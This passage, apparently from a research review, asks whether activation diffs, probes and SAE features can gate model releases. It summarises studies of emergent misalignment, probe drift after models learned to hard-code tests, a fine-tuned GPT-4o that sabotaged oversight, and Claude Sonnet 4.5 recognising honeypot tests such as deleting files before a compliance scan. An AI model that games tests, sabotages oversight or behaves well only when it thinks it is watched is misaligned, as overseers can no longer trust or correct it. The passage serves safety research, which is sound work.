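The evil vector clearly carries information about misbehaviour, but a gate that used it alone would have either blocked a quarter of the safe checkpoints or let through about one in seven dangerous ones. The seven vectors, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence, did far better. But the 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, and Nghiem and colleagues calibrated each fit on other runs of the same model. A developer without many graded runs to calibrate on could not expect these error rates.

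### Movement that has nothing to do with the trait

Almost any fine-tuning moves the activations, and part of that movement can fall along a trait vector by accident. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of a Qwen model, most of them fine-tuned towards a different trait. On 50 neutral prompts, about half of each copy's shift lay along one direction shared by all 24. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed at least slightly the same way, even when the two traits were opposites in behaviour. The copies started from a base model that had not been trained as an assistant, so some of the shared movement may come from learning to answer questions at all. An update from one release to the next might have less of it.

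As a control, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice on the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. The harmless training moved one model 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and another 65% as far. Yet misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after harmless training, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous training. The pattern across the seven vectors distinguished the two cases well. But a monitor that used only the movement along the main direction of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints from long training on harmless data.

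A developer can allow for this by fine-tuning a copy of the old model on harmless data, using the same method as for the candidate, and measuring that copy's shift too. If the copy shifts by 0.4 along the flattery vector and the candidate shifts by 0.6, the developer needs to explain only the remaining 0.2.

Trait vectors also overlap. The average size of the cosine between two of the seven directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 across the four models. With a cosine of 0.4, a shift of 1.0 along the harmlessness vector alone would register as 0.4 on the honesty vector, even if the model were as honest as before. Nghiem and colleagues therefore advise against reading the seven scores as separate measurements of seven traits. A check on the honesty score alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, which would make sense if the honesty vector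 picks up a general shift towards misbehaviour.

The wording of the instructions also matters. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 without changing their meaning, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the originals. They ranked the checkpoints almost as well, but at the same threshold the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. A developer that rewrites its prompts between releases should recalibrate before comparing scores.

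### One number or an open list

A trait vector cannot reveal a trait that nobody thought to name. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) goes further than most work, with an inventory of 53 traits and 40 questions to bring out each one. But such an inventory is unlikely to include an unspoken assumption that the user is a woman, or a refusal to give recipes on copyright grounds.

A crosscoder gives the reviewer a list of differences to interpret, without starting from a named trait. Comparing the averaged shift with every feature of an SAE also produces such a list. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, fine-tuned a Llama model on bad medical advice and ranked 131,072 features by how closely each matched the shift. The researchers then picked ten of the top 200 that seemed relevant, using steering, their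 own reading and labels written by Claude. The ten included features for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, scams and deliberate nonsense. Removing all ten from the model significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them.

Someone who had guessed "evil" in advance would have found part of this change, but probably nobody would have made a vector for nonsense. The list took much more work to read and had no scale to judge it by. To the researchers' surprise, the ten features also grew stronger, though less so, in a harmless copy trained on good medical advice. A reviewer who saw only the list for that copy might have blocked its release.

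A developer can combine the two methods by using a crosscoder or an SAE to find an unexpected change, then building a trait vector for it and calibrating that vector for use on every later release. Running the vector takes much less compute than the search that led to it, and the vector's score has a known error rate.

### When the encoding drifts

The shift score assumes that $v$ represents the same trait in both models, but training can break this assumption. If the new model encodes flattery along a direction whose cosine with $v$ is only 0.3, a shift of 1.0 towards flattery registers as 0.3. A low reading can mean that the trait is absent or that the vector no longer matches the trait's direction. This change in direction is called representation drift, and it can happen even when no one has penalised the model for its probe score.

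*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found gradual drift of this kind during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The researchers applied one fixed SAE throughout a training run and compared the features active in each checkpoint with those active in the starting model. The overlap fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, so about 28% of the active set had changed by the end. Drift was more than four times as large near the output as in the early layers. The SAE rebuilt the activations almost as well at the end as at the start, so the change probably wasn't caused by the SAE failing. But even at the start, the SAE left more than half of the activations' variance unexplained, and what happened in that part is unknown.

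Probes can fail much faster. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The kind of update also matters. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four safety probes, without retraining them, after 12 kinds of update to two models. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run, barely affected the probes. Fine-tuning, which produces most new releases, often made them worse.

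*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) reports a more worrying case. It trained models to write code in a setting where hard-coding the expected result earned the most reward and no probe affected the reward. The models learned to hard-code, and the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, roughly what guessing would achieve. The share of responses in which the models called hard-coding acceptable rose from between 10% and 40% to between 45% and 65%. One reading is that the models had stopped representing hard-coding as a kind of deception. If so, the old probes stopped working because something like a value had changed, which is the kind of change a release gate is meant to catch.

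Other evidence is more reassuring. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors at many points in the original training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet adding them to the finished chat model still brought out the traits. The vectors changed direction mostly early in training, and those from neighbouring checkpoints stayed close together, so a vector may remain usable after one modest update. But a vector that works for steering can still be poor for measurement. With a cosine of 0.3, an old vector can make a model act evil if added strongly enough, but projecting onto it would capture less than a third of a shift in the final vector's direction.

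In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" without requiring a valid proof, and in some runs the model ended up giving that answer on at least 80% of the puzzles where it was false. On the simpler puzzles, a probe fitted before this training could still recover the correct answer from the activations of a model that had collapsed in this way. A developer who tracked only that probe would have seen nothing wrong, because the probe detected what the model represented as true and the training had changed what it said.

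### What refitting restores

The obvious repair is to run the labelled examples through the new checkpoint and retrain the probe. This usually restores the probe's ability to tell the classes apart. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites work by Duan in which retraining recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC the old probes had lost. In the coding experiment, a new probe trained on examples from the same setting detected hard-coding perfectly.

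The old probe often still ranks examples correctly, and only its threshold is wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure*, refitting the probe changed the AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, yet the old threshold no longer produced the intended rate of false alarms. Suppose harmless text used to score around 0.1, harmful text around 0.6, and the threshold was 0.3. If an update adds 0.25 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags most harmless text. Nghiem and colleagues saw the opposite error when they calibrated a monitor on a light form of fine-tuning and tested it on full fine-tuning. The AUROC stayed above 0.9, but the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

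Some fixes that work for a monitor would ruin a comparison between checkpoints. One method, tried on compressed models, subtracts the new model's average activation from each of its activations before applying the old probe. This can restore detection of harmful text. But the shift score is the difference between the two models' averages, so subtracting each model's own average would make the score zero for every candidate.

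Refitting creates a similar problem. The developer can subtract one reading from another only if both use the same vector. If the old probe and a new one both read 0.3, the model may still have changed, because the two probes have different directions and scales. A sensible precaution is to build $v$ separately from each model and measure both models with both vectors. If the two scores agree, drift probably isn't distorting the result. If they disagree, the encoding has changed, which may deserve investigation even when the behaviour looks fine.

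A refitted probe also doesn't show how the model now represents the trait. People supply the labels, so a new probe can learn to separate hard-coded answers from honest ones even if the model no longer represents hard-coding as deceptive. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* makes the related point that realigning a probe restores access to what the model stores but doesn't show whether that content is right. If even a new probe fails, the information may have disappeared, or the probed layer may never have held it.

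The developer rebuilds trait vectors from answers that the model gives when told to act out a trait, but a model can play a villain on request without being inclined to behave like one. A rebuilt vector therefore locates the trait, and the developer still needs the neutral prompts to measure how far the model has moved towards it without being asked. Recalibration also failed when Nghiem and colleagues started from models that were already misaligned. Their monitor did not detect the problem, and recalibrating it didn't restore a comparable balance of misses and false alarms. A developer could easily face the same situation, since a fault that slipped into the last release could make the next one harder to judge.

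### When reading the answers is enough

Internal measurement takes effort, and sometimes the output already contains everything the probe detects. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic, using a reward that wrongly accepted a certain incorrect answer, and printed that answer in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A probe identified the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the model's answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.565.

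The experimenter then tried to produce a subtler cheat by requiring the model to show its working. The model learned to do the arithmetic properly instead, so there was no hidden cheat for a probe to detect. The experiment used one tiny model, one artificial task and a single run of each version, and a larger model might well have learned to disguise the cheat. It is still reasonable to expect developers to compare any probe in a release gate with the simplest check of the output before concluding that the probe detects something the check misses.

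By this standard, the seven-vector monitor is useful mainly because it takes little compute. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the graded answers did, four earlier and four later. It needs only one pass over 115 prompts, with no answers to generate or grade, so a developer could run it on every checkpoint and save the full behavioural tests for those it flags. This saving matters less for a final release decision, when a company can run the full tests anyway. To be useful there, a probe would have to detect something the answers don't show.

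## Whether an internal difference predicts a change in values

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, provides the best evidence that an internal check can detect something a model's answers don't show. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found one feature that separated all the misaligned models in their main experiment from all the well-behaved ones. The feature also rose in a few models that their main behavioural test had scored as harmless.

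### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. This is about as close as researchers can come to changing a model's values on demand, because the new disposition appears in situations the training data didn't cover.

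Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One subtly wrong answer told someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take a daily aspirin beforehand, which would thin the blood. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In the four fields they break down in detail, the copies trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers 56% to 71% of the time, compared with about 20% after training on insecure code and zero after training on correct advice.

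The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, so it could hardly have taught the model everything about how a villain behaves. The researchers suspected that the training drew on something the model already had.

### From two million features to ten

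To find out what that was, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the version of GPT-4o from before any chat training. Their diff has two steps. First, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and subtracted the averages, as in the simplest diff, but separately for each feature. They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by average increase, and kept the top 1,000.

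In the second step, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and graded the answers. They took the 40 features that produced the most misbehaviour and increased the strength of each as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. This left ten features. They then subtracted these features from the misaligned models, which reduced misbehaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had only the tenth-largest rise. In ordinary text it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats to prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak strength distinguished such prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 57%, and many of those answers were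 in the style of a comic-book villain. The next three features by effect all related to sarcasm and ranked 89th, 31st and 55th by size of rise.

The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, including their other habits. In an experiment that directly supports this, adding the toxic persona feature to the original model made it better at predicting the answers in every wrong-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in nearly every correct-advice dataset.

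The feature can be a good sign that a model has changed, but it doesn't account for everything that changed. Steering with it produced illegal recommendations 54% of the time but no factual errors, whereas the models trained on wrong advice got facts wrong 61% to 92% of the time.

### How the toxic persona feature compared with behaviour

| What GPT-4o was fine-tuned on | Main misalignment score | Toxic persona feature |
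|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice or insecure code | well above zero | rose enough to separate every model from the aligned ones |
| Correct advice or secure code | 0% | stayed below the level of the misaligned models |
| Mostly correct answers, 5% bad | 0% | rose substantially |
| Solutions that cheat on coding tests | 0% | rose, but less than in the misaligned models |
| Human-written code, mathematics and answers | below 1% if the model stayed coherent | not very active |

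The perfect separation in the first two rows is impressive, but the researchers had picked this feature because it rose in misaligned models and could produce misalignment, and they then tested it on largely the same models. The copies trained on subtly wrong advice are a slightly fairer test, because the researchers didn't use them to rank the features. For the strongest features, the activations on a single test question were enough to classify a model accurately. Questions designed to bring out misbehaviour worked better than ordinary instructions, so a developer would have to choose the prompts with some care.

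For the 5% result, Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Malicious answers began to appear when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data, far above the level at which the feature rose. The researchers see monitoring the feature as a way to detect trouble earlier. However, they compared separate models trained on different amounts of bad data rather than following one model over time, so the experiment does not show that a model with a raised feature will go on to misbehave. In the code experiment, the rate of insecure code also rose before the rate of malicious answers did, so testing for insecure code would have given some warning too.

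The case of cheating on coding tests is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that passed by altering, skipping or hard-coding the tests. The main evaluation found nothing wrong with the resulting model, but other evaluations found that it behaved worse than a copy trained on honest solutions. It sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of the scenarios where it could, compared with 22.9% for the copy. It confidently answered 17.8% of questions that required tools it didn't have, compared with 6.6% for the copy. The toxic persona feature had therefore risen in a model that was worse in ways that the test used to select the feature didn't cover. A release gate would need results like this, but Wang and colleagues call it only suggestive, and it rests on one kind of training.

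In an apparent case of the opposite error, some models trained on human-written data scored moderately or highly for misalignment while the feature stayed fairly inactive. The researchers argue that this was a different effect. The high scores went together with garbled answers, and harmless datasets produced them almost as often as faulty ones. One answer that the grader counted as misaligned advised a user to urinate on their own lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. This is weak evidence of a change in values, and here the internal measurement was arguably more accurate than the grader's score.

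The feature's activation also tracked the models' recovery when they were retrained. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to lower the misalignment score of a model misaligned by insecure code to 0.1%, and the activation fell too. Retraining on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but the activation didn't return to its original level, and this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The remaining activation may have reflected that tendency, though a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish this.

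### Large movements and important ones

The OpenAI researchers ranked features by how much they rose and steered only the top 1,000, because steering takes more compute than ranking. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing, two of the same researchers, explain that the features that changed most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. A feature that barely changed may still strongly affect what the model writes, but it won't be steered if it falls outside the top 1,000.

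Their alternative, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

$$\text{attribution}_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the model's activations on the prompt and $\bar{a}$ is its average activations over many prompts, so the second bracket measures how far the feature is above its usual level. The vector $g$ describes how the model's error in predicting the answer changes as the activations change, so $g\cdot d_i$ is negative if strengthening the feature makes the answer more likely. For example, a table-formatting feature might be 1.0 above its usual level, with $g\cdot d_i=-0.01$, and a contempt feature 0.2 above, with $g\cdot d_i=-0.5$. The formatting feature is five times as far above its usual level, but its attribution is only 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the contempt feature.

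The researchers tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the difference in attribution. They did the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a fault similar to the one in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference did. The same feature ranked first by attribution both times. It responded to heated political argument, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

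Attribution can't simply replace the diff in a gate, because it needs examples of the bad answers. It helps explain faults that somebody has already found, while a diff is supposed to help find faults nobody knows about. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation difference to work less well after broad fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once. Release updates usually involve this kind of fine-tuning.

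A replication on open models supports the same conclusion. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They compared each model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so that shifts caused by the subject matter would cancel out. Even so, most of the 200 features that had risen or fallen the most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or particular words.

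The researchers picked 126 features whose labels sounded relevant and steered with each, and 25 of them, about one in five, produced misaligned answers. Features drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never produced coherent misalignment, so reading the labels helped. The size of a feature's shift had no correlation with its effect. The list therefore probably contains something useful to a reviewer, but its order doesn't help much in finding it.

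Vetter and colleagues also found that steering can exaggerate a feature's effect. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62% of its answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning had never taken that model above 35%. Researchers choose the steering strength, and the model may never activate the feature that strongly by itself.

### Features that fall

The first version of the OpenAI study covered only features that rose. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) applies the same method to the 1,000 features that fell most. The feature that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. In web text, it responds to instructional, explanatory writing. When the researchers restored it by steering, misalignment dropped below 1% in all their misaligned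 models, and incoherence stayed below 1%. No other feature on the list did this without making the models less coherent.

Suppressing these features in the original model often did little. The researchers infer that the features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it. If a feature has become less active, a developer who tests it only by suppressing it in the old release could therefore conclude that it doesn't matter. Restoring it in the candidate is more informative. Vetter and colleagues saw a similar pattern in open models. In a Gemma model trained on bad medical data, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. A reviewer would probably have mistaken a drop in that feature for a change in style.

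### Harmless training can raise the same features

The perfect separation in GPT-4o doesn't fully carry over to smaller models. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Llama's ten suspicious features also rose after harmless medical training, so the rise isn't specific to bad training. Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this. When one of the researchers repeated the bad-advice training with three random seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 features were the same each time, including all ten suspicious ones.

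The researchers guess, with what they call extremely low confidence, that chat training may suppress these features so strongly that any further fine-tuning makes some of them more active again. A commenter on the project suggested that narrow fine-tuning makes a model slightly worse at everything, including acting as an assistant should. If either is right, these features would become more active after many harmless updates.

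Vetter and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the feature from the behaviour more clearly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 features linked to misalignment, then fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature's activation rose in 21 of the 23 cases. Yet when they tested models trained on such documents for three of the features, the models did not become coherently misaligned. Many of the models' answers resembled web text, so the experiment is a poor stand-in for a product update. But it does show that training on stories about villains can raise a "villain" feature without making the model act coherently like a villain in conversation. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents did produce misalignment, in up to about 10% of answers.

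### Comparing the answers instead

If reading the labels matters more than the size of the shift, a developer might skip the internals and have a language model compare the two versions' answers. Kempf and colleagues tested two ways of comparing answers. In the first, a language model described the differences between paired answers, and the method grouped the descriptions into hypotheses such as "the new model gives more harmful advice". The second used an SAE to find features that were more common in one model's answers. A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

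The two methods' findings were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. The language model's hypotheses were easier to use because they described behaviour. For example, it reported that the newer Gemini release used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model detected that a copy of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 496.

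This result doesn't directly test internal diffs, because both methods had access only to the models' answers. The SAE belonged to a third model that read those answers, so neither method measured the activations of the models being compared. The experiment shows that an SAE adds little when its only input is text that a language model can read directly. A diff of the models' own activations might still add something, as it did for the GPT-4o that had learned to cheat. Showing this properly would require running an internal diff and a good output-comparison method on the same pairs of models and counting the harmful changes each finds, which none of these studies did.

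The differences between the two releases in the Gemini comparison were mostly in formatting and style, including more equations and a less conversational tone. This suggests that a reviewer would mostly see differences of this kind and would have to find any change in values among them.

### Test models that may be too easy to diff

Nearly all the evidence that diffs can reveal a change in values comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually by training them on thousands of examples of one kind. Such narrow training may itself make the change easy to find. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied this with 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some were trained on false facts about baking, some on bad medical advice, and others to keep a word secret.

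Narrow training leaves a trace inside the model that appears even when it processes unrelated text. When the researchers amplified this trace and added it back to the altered model, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained to hold false beliefs about cakes responded to a request for a joke with something like a recipe. The researchers gave such clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the training had been for. The agent identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models with five chances to question them, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty chances but no clues.

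Ordinary chat training left little or no trace that the same method could read. Minder and colleagues think narrow training leaves a strong trace because every example shares the same theme, and the model can reduce its error by always keeping that theme slightly active. They tested this by mixing unrelated web text into the training data of models with planted false beliefs. One part web text to ten parts training data weakened the trace considerably. With equal parts, no agent could reliably identify the topic. Most of the models still absorbed the false beliefs, although a small Llama model absorbed them less well.

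So the dilution in any realistic update can hide a change from this method without removing it. The researchers conclude that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for real ones, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training such stand-ins. Their method is simple, and they did not run the dilution test with crosscoders or on models with bad values, so other diffs may detect diluted changes better.

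The toxic persona's rise at 5% bad data only partly answers this worry, because each dataset was still narrow, with examples all about code or all about health. A company's update might combine coding, conversation, safety and several languages. The GPT-4o experiment does suggest that measuring a feature chosen beforehand can work when only a small part of the data is bad. An open search would have to pick out the same feature from everything else that the update had changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing their study as a relatively straightforward audit because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and they already knew which behaviour to look for.

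### Detecting a change and judging it

That prior knowledge matters for a gate because Wang and colleagues' method requires the researcher to supply a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a grader that can recognise it. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona fell from 10th to 58th, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. A patient reviewer might still have found the important features by reading the labels, but the steering step would still need a grader to judge which answers are worse.

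The result can depend on the grader's definition of "worse". Wang and colleagues counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. They did not count a wish for more power that was neither malicious nor illegal, although they agreed that this might be undesirable in ChatGPT. By this standard, a candidate that had begun to express such wishes could score 0%. Another company might stop a release over the same answers, even if it found the same internal difference.

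A reviewer also can't tell from a feature's label whether a rise or a fall is an improvement. A drop in the assistant persona feature was a bad sign in models trained on wrong advice. But when the researchers suppressed the feature by steering, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which might be what a developer wants from an update meant to improve fiction writing. The toxic persona feature also responds to passages that a user has flagged as offensive, so a model trained to recognise abuse better could conceivably show a rise in that feature while becoming safer. A loss of polite uncertainty could be good or bad, depending on whether the old model hedged needlessly.

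A gate therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the diff. Before training, the developer could write down what the update is supposed to change and which changes would be unacceptable. After the comparison, reviewers would set aside the internal changes they expected and test both versions for behaviours related to the unexpected ones. For the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat, a rise in the toxic persona would have been a reason to look beyond the main evaluation, and tests of deception and sabotage would then have justified blocking it.

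This procedure depends on a test that can bring the behaviour out. If a candidate behaves well in every test but a worrying feature has risen, the developer has to decide whether the rise alone is enough to stop the release. The experiments on GPT-4o offer limited help with that decision. The researchers could call a rise at 5% bad data an early warning because they had put the bad data there. A developer who saw the same rise after an ordinary update wouldn't know whether it signalled a problem.

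## How developers have used internal comparisons before release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic compared the model with an earlier checkpoint and noticed that it had become more inclined to treat safety tests as fake. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed this recognition to see whether the model would still behave well. Anthropic describes both experiments in the model's *System Card* (2025), its published report on how it tested the model. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had examined a frontier model's internals in this way before a release.

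### The diff of Sonnet 4.5

The comparison covered post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint from this stage and confirmed that it worked about equally well on others. They ran an early checkpoint and the final model on the same sets of prompts, averaged each feature's activation over the words, and ranked the features by how much that average rose from the early checkpoint to the final model. Because both checkpoints came from the same unreleased model, the ranking showed what post-training had changed, but not how the new model differed from Sonnet 4, which customers were already using and which a release gate would normally compare against.

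Some of the prompts were honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance and a motive to do something wrong. In one, an AI has been sharing its company's techniques with outsiders. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files beforehand without leaving a record.

On the honeypots, the feature that rose most responds to fake or suspicious content, and a feature for machine-generated text was also in the top ten. On a set of blackmail scenarios, the top ten included features for fictional content and for writing about AI safety. The researchers measured activations on the honeypots only while the model read the prompt, so the rise there couldn't simply reflect the model's own written remarks about being tested.

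The top ten for the honeypots also included features for fragments of words, polite endings to requests, and colons in a common data format. On ordinary chat questions, the largest changes were in features for the layout of a conversation, and on ordinary documents hardly anything changed. The ranking did not separate the features about fakery from the ones about punctuation. The researchers had a reason to notice the features about fakery, because during training the model had output more and more statements that it was being tested.

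Some of the changes were encouraging. The features whose activity fell most on the honeypots included one for harmful AI characters that talk like mystics and one for prompts that describe misaligned AIs to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model really had improved. On a test of sycophancy, features for factual explanation became more active, and behavioural tests also found the model less sycophantic than its predecessors. None of the features that changed were for deception or secrecy, though the researchers cautioned that their experiments were "far from airtight".

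### Exaggerating the difference between two models

The researchers also compared the models' outputs, using a method called logit diff amplification. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method takes the difference between the new model's scores and the old model's, and adds a multiple of it to the new model's scores:

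$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}}).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the new model, setting it to −1 gives the old one, and setting it to 1 doubles the change between them. In an invented example, the next word can only be "test" or "task". The old model scores them 0 and 3, so it writes "test" 5% of the time. The new model scores them 1 and 3, which raises the share to 12%. With $\alpha=1$, the scores become 2 and 3, and the share rises to 27%. A habit too rare to show up in a small test may then become common enough to notice.

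Anthropic amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its early checkpoint, and between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, amplification made the model call the scenario a test more often, and often sooner. In one scenario, an AI was $200,000 short of a revenue target that would decide whether it kept its role. Sonnet 4 treated this as a business problem. Sonnet 4.5 began the same way and then said the scenario was a test, while the amplified model said so almost immediately. In another scenario, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only when amplified. This suggests that the model may sometimes have suspected a test without saying so.

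This method needs no SAE or labels, and it can use the last release as its reference. However, it can detect only changes that affect the next-word scores, and it shows the behaviour of a model that nobody intends to ship. Amplification also made Sonnet 4.5 blunt to the point of rudeness, probably because Anthropic had trained it to be less sycophantic. A reviewer who saw only the amplified answers might have objected to rudeness that customers would never encounter.

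### Suppressing the recognition

Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaved when it stated that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Discarding the answers that mentioned a test would not solve the problem if the model could also recognise a test without saying so.

The researchers therefore chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Four were the features from the diff, and six were other SAE features, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. They made the remaining four by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from its activations on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every word, and graded what it did.

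| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features, which reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts.

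The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations in which another AI played the auditor. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It did not use the data unless the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, in which case it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy. In a scenario about a mine that was poisoning villages downstream, the unsteered model recognised a test and declined to take part, while the steered model prioritised production. None of the steered versions showed more concerning behaviour overall than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

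### What the experiment settled

The results are good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on the honeypots depended on whatever these directions represent. If any disturbance of the same size could have caused the misbehaviour, the random features should have caused some too. However, the researchers gave the random features the same length as the other SAE features but did not standardise the lengths of the four directions built from pairs of prompts. An effect of one of those four could be partly due to a larger disturbance.

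The experiment also suggests that post-training did more than teach the model to recognise tests. When the researchers repeated it on an early checkpoint, steering to suppress this recognition produced more misaligned actions than it did in the final model, in some cases more than Sonnet 4's 11%. If post-training had only taught the model to recognise tests, the steered final model should have misbehaved about as often as the steered early one.

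The 8–9% figure is the worst result among 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without making the answers incoherent. It therefore doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave in use. It also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4 once the recognition was gone, because a gap of two or three percentage points on 100 prompts could easily be chance. The comparison was also uneven, because Anthropic did not steer Sonnet 4, which may have recognised some of the tests as well. Steering both models would have given a fairer measure of the change from one release to the next.

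It is also hard to know what the directions represent. A direction might combine suspicion of a test with something closer to conscience, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the prompt pairs mention nothing good or bad. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the compliance scenario, one steered version deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which unsteered models don't usually do when they misbehave.

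To find out whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers took 1,000 answers from the early checkpoint, ten for each honeypot. They used the early checkpoint because the final model gave too few answers that did not mention a test. Among such answers, the four features from the diff predicted which would be misaligned slightly better than chance. So recognizing a test seems to have some influence on the model's behavior without steering, but it explains little of why the model behaves well on one attempt and badly on the next.

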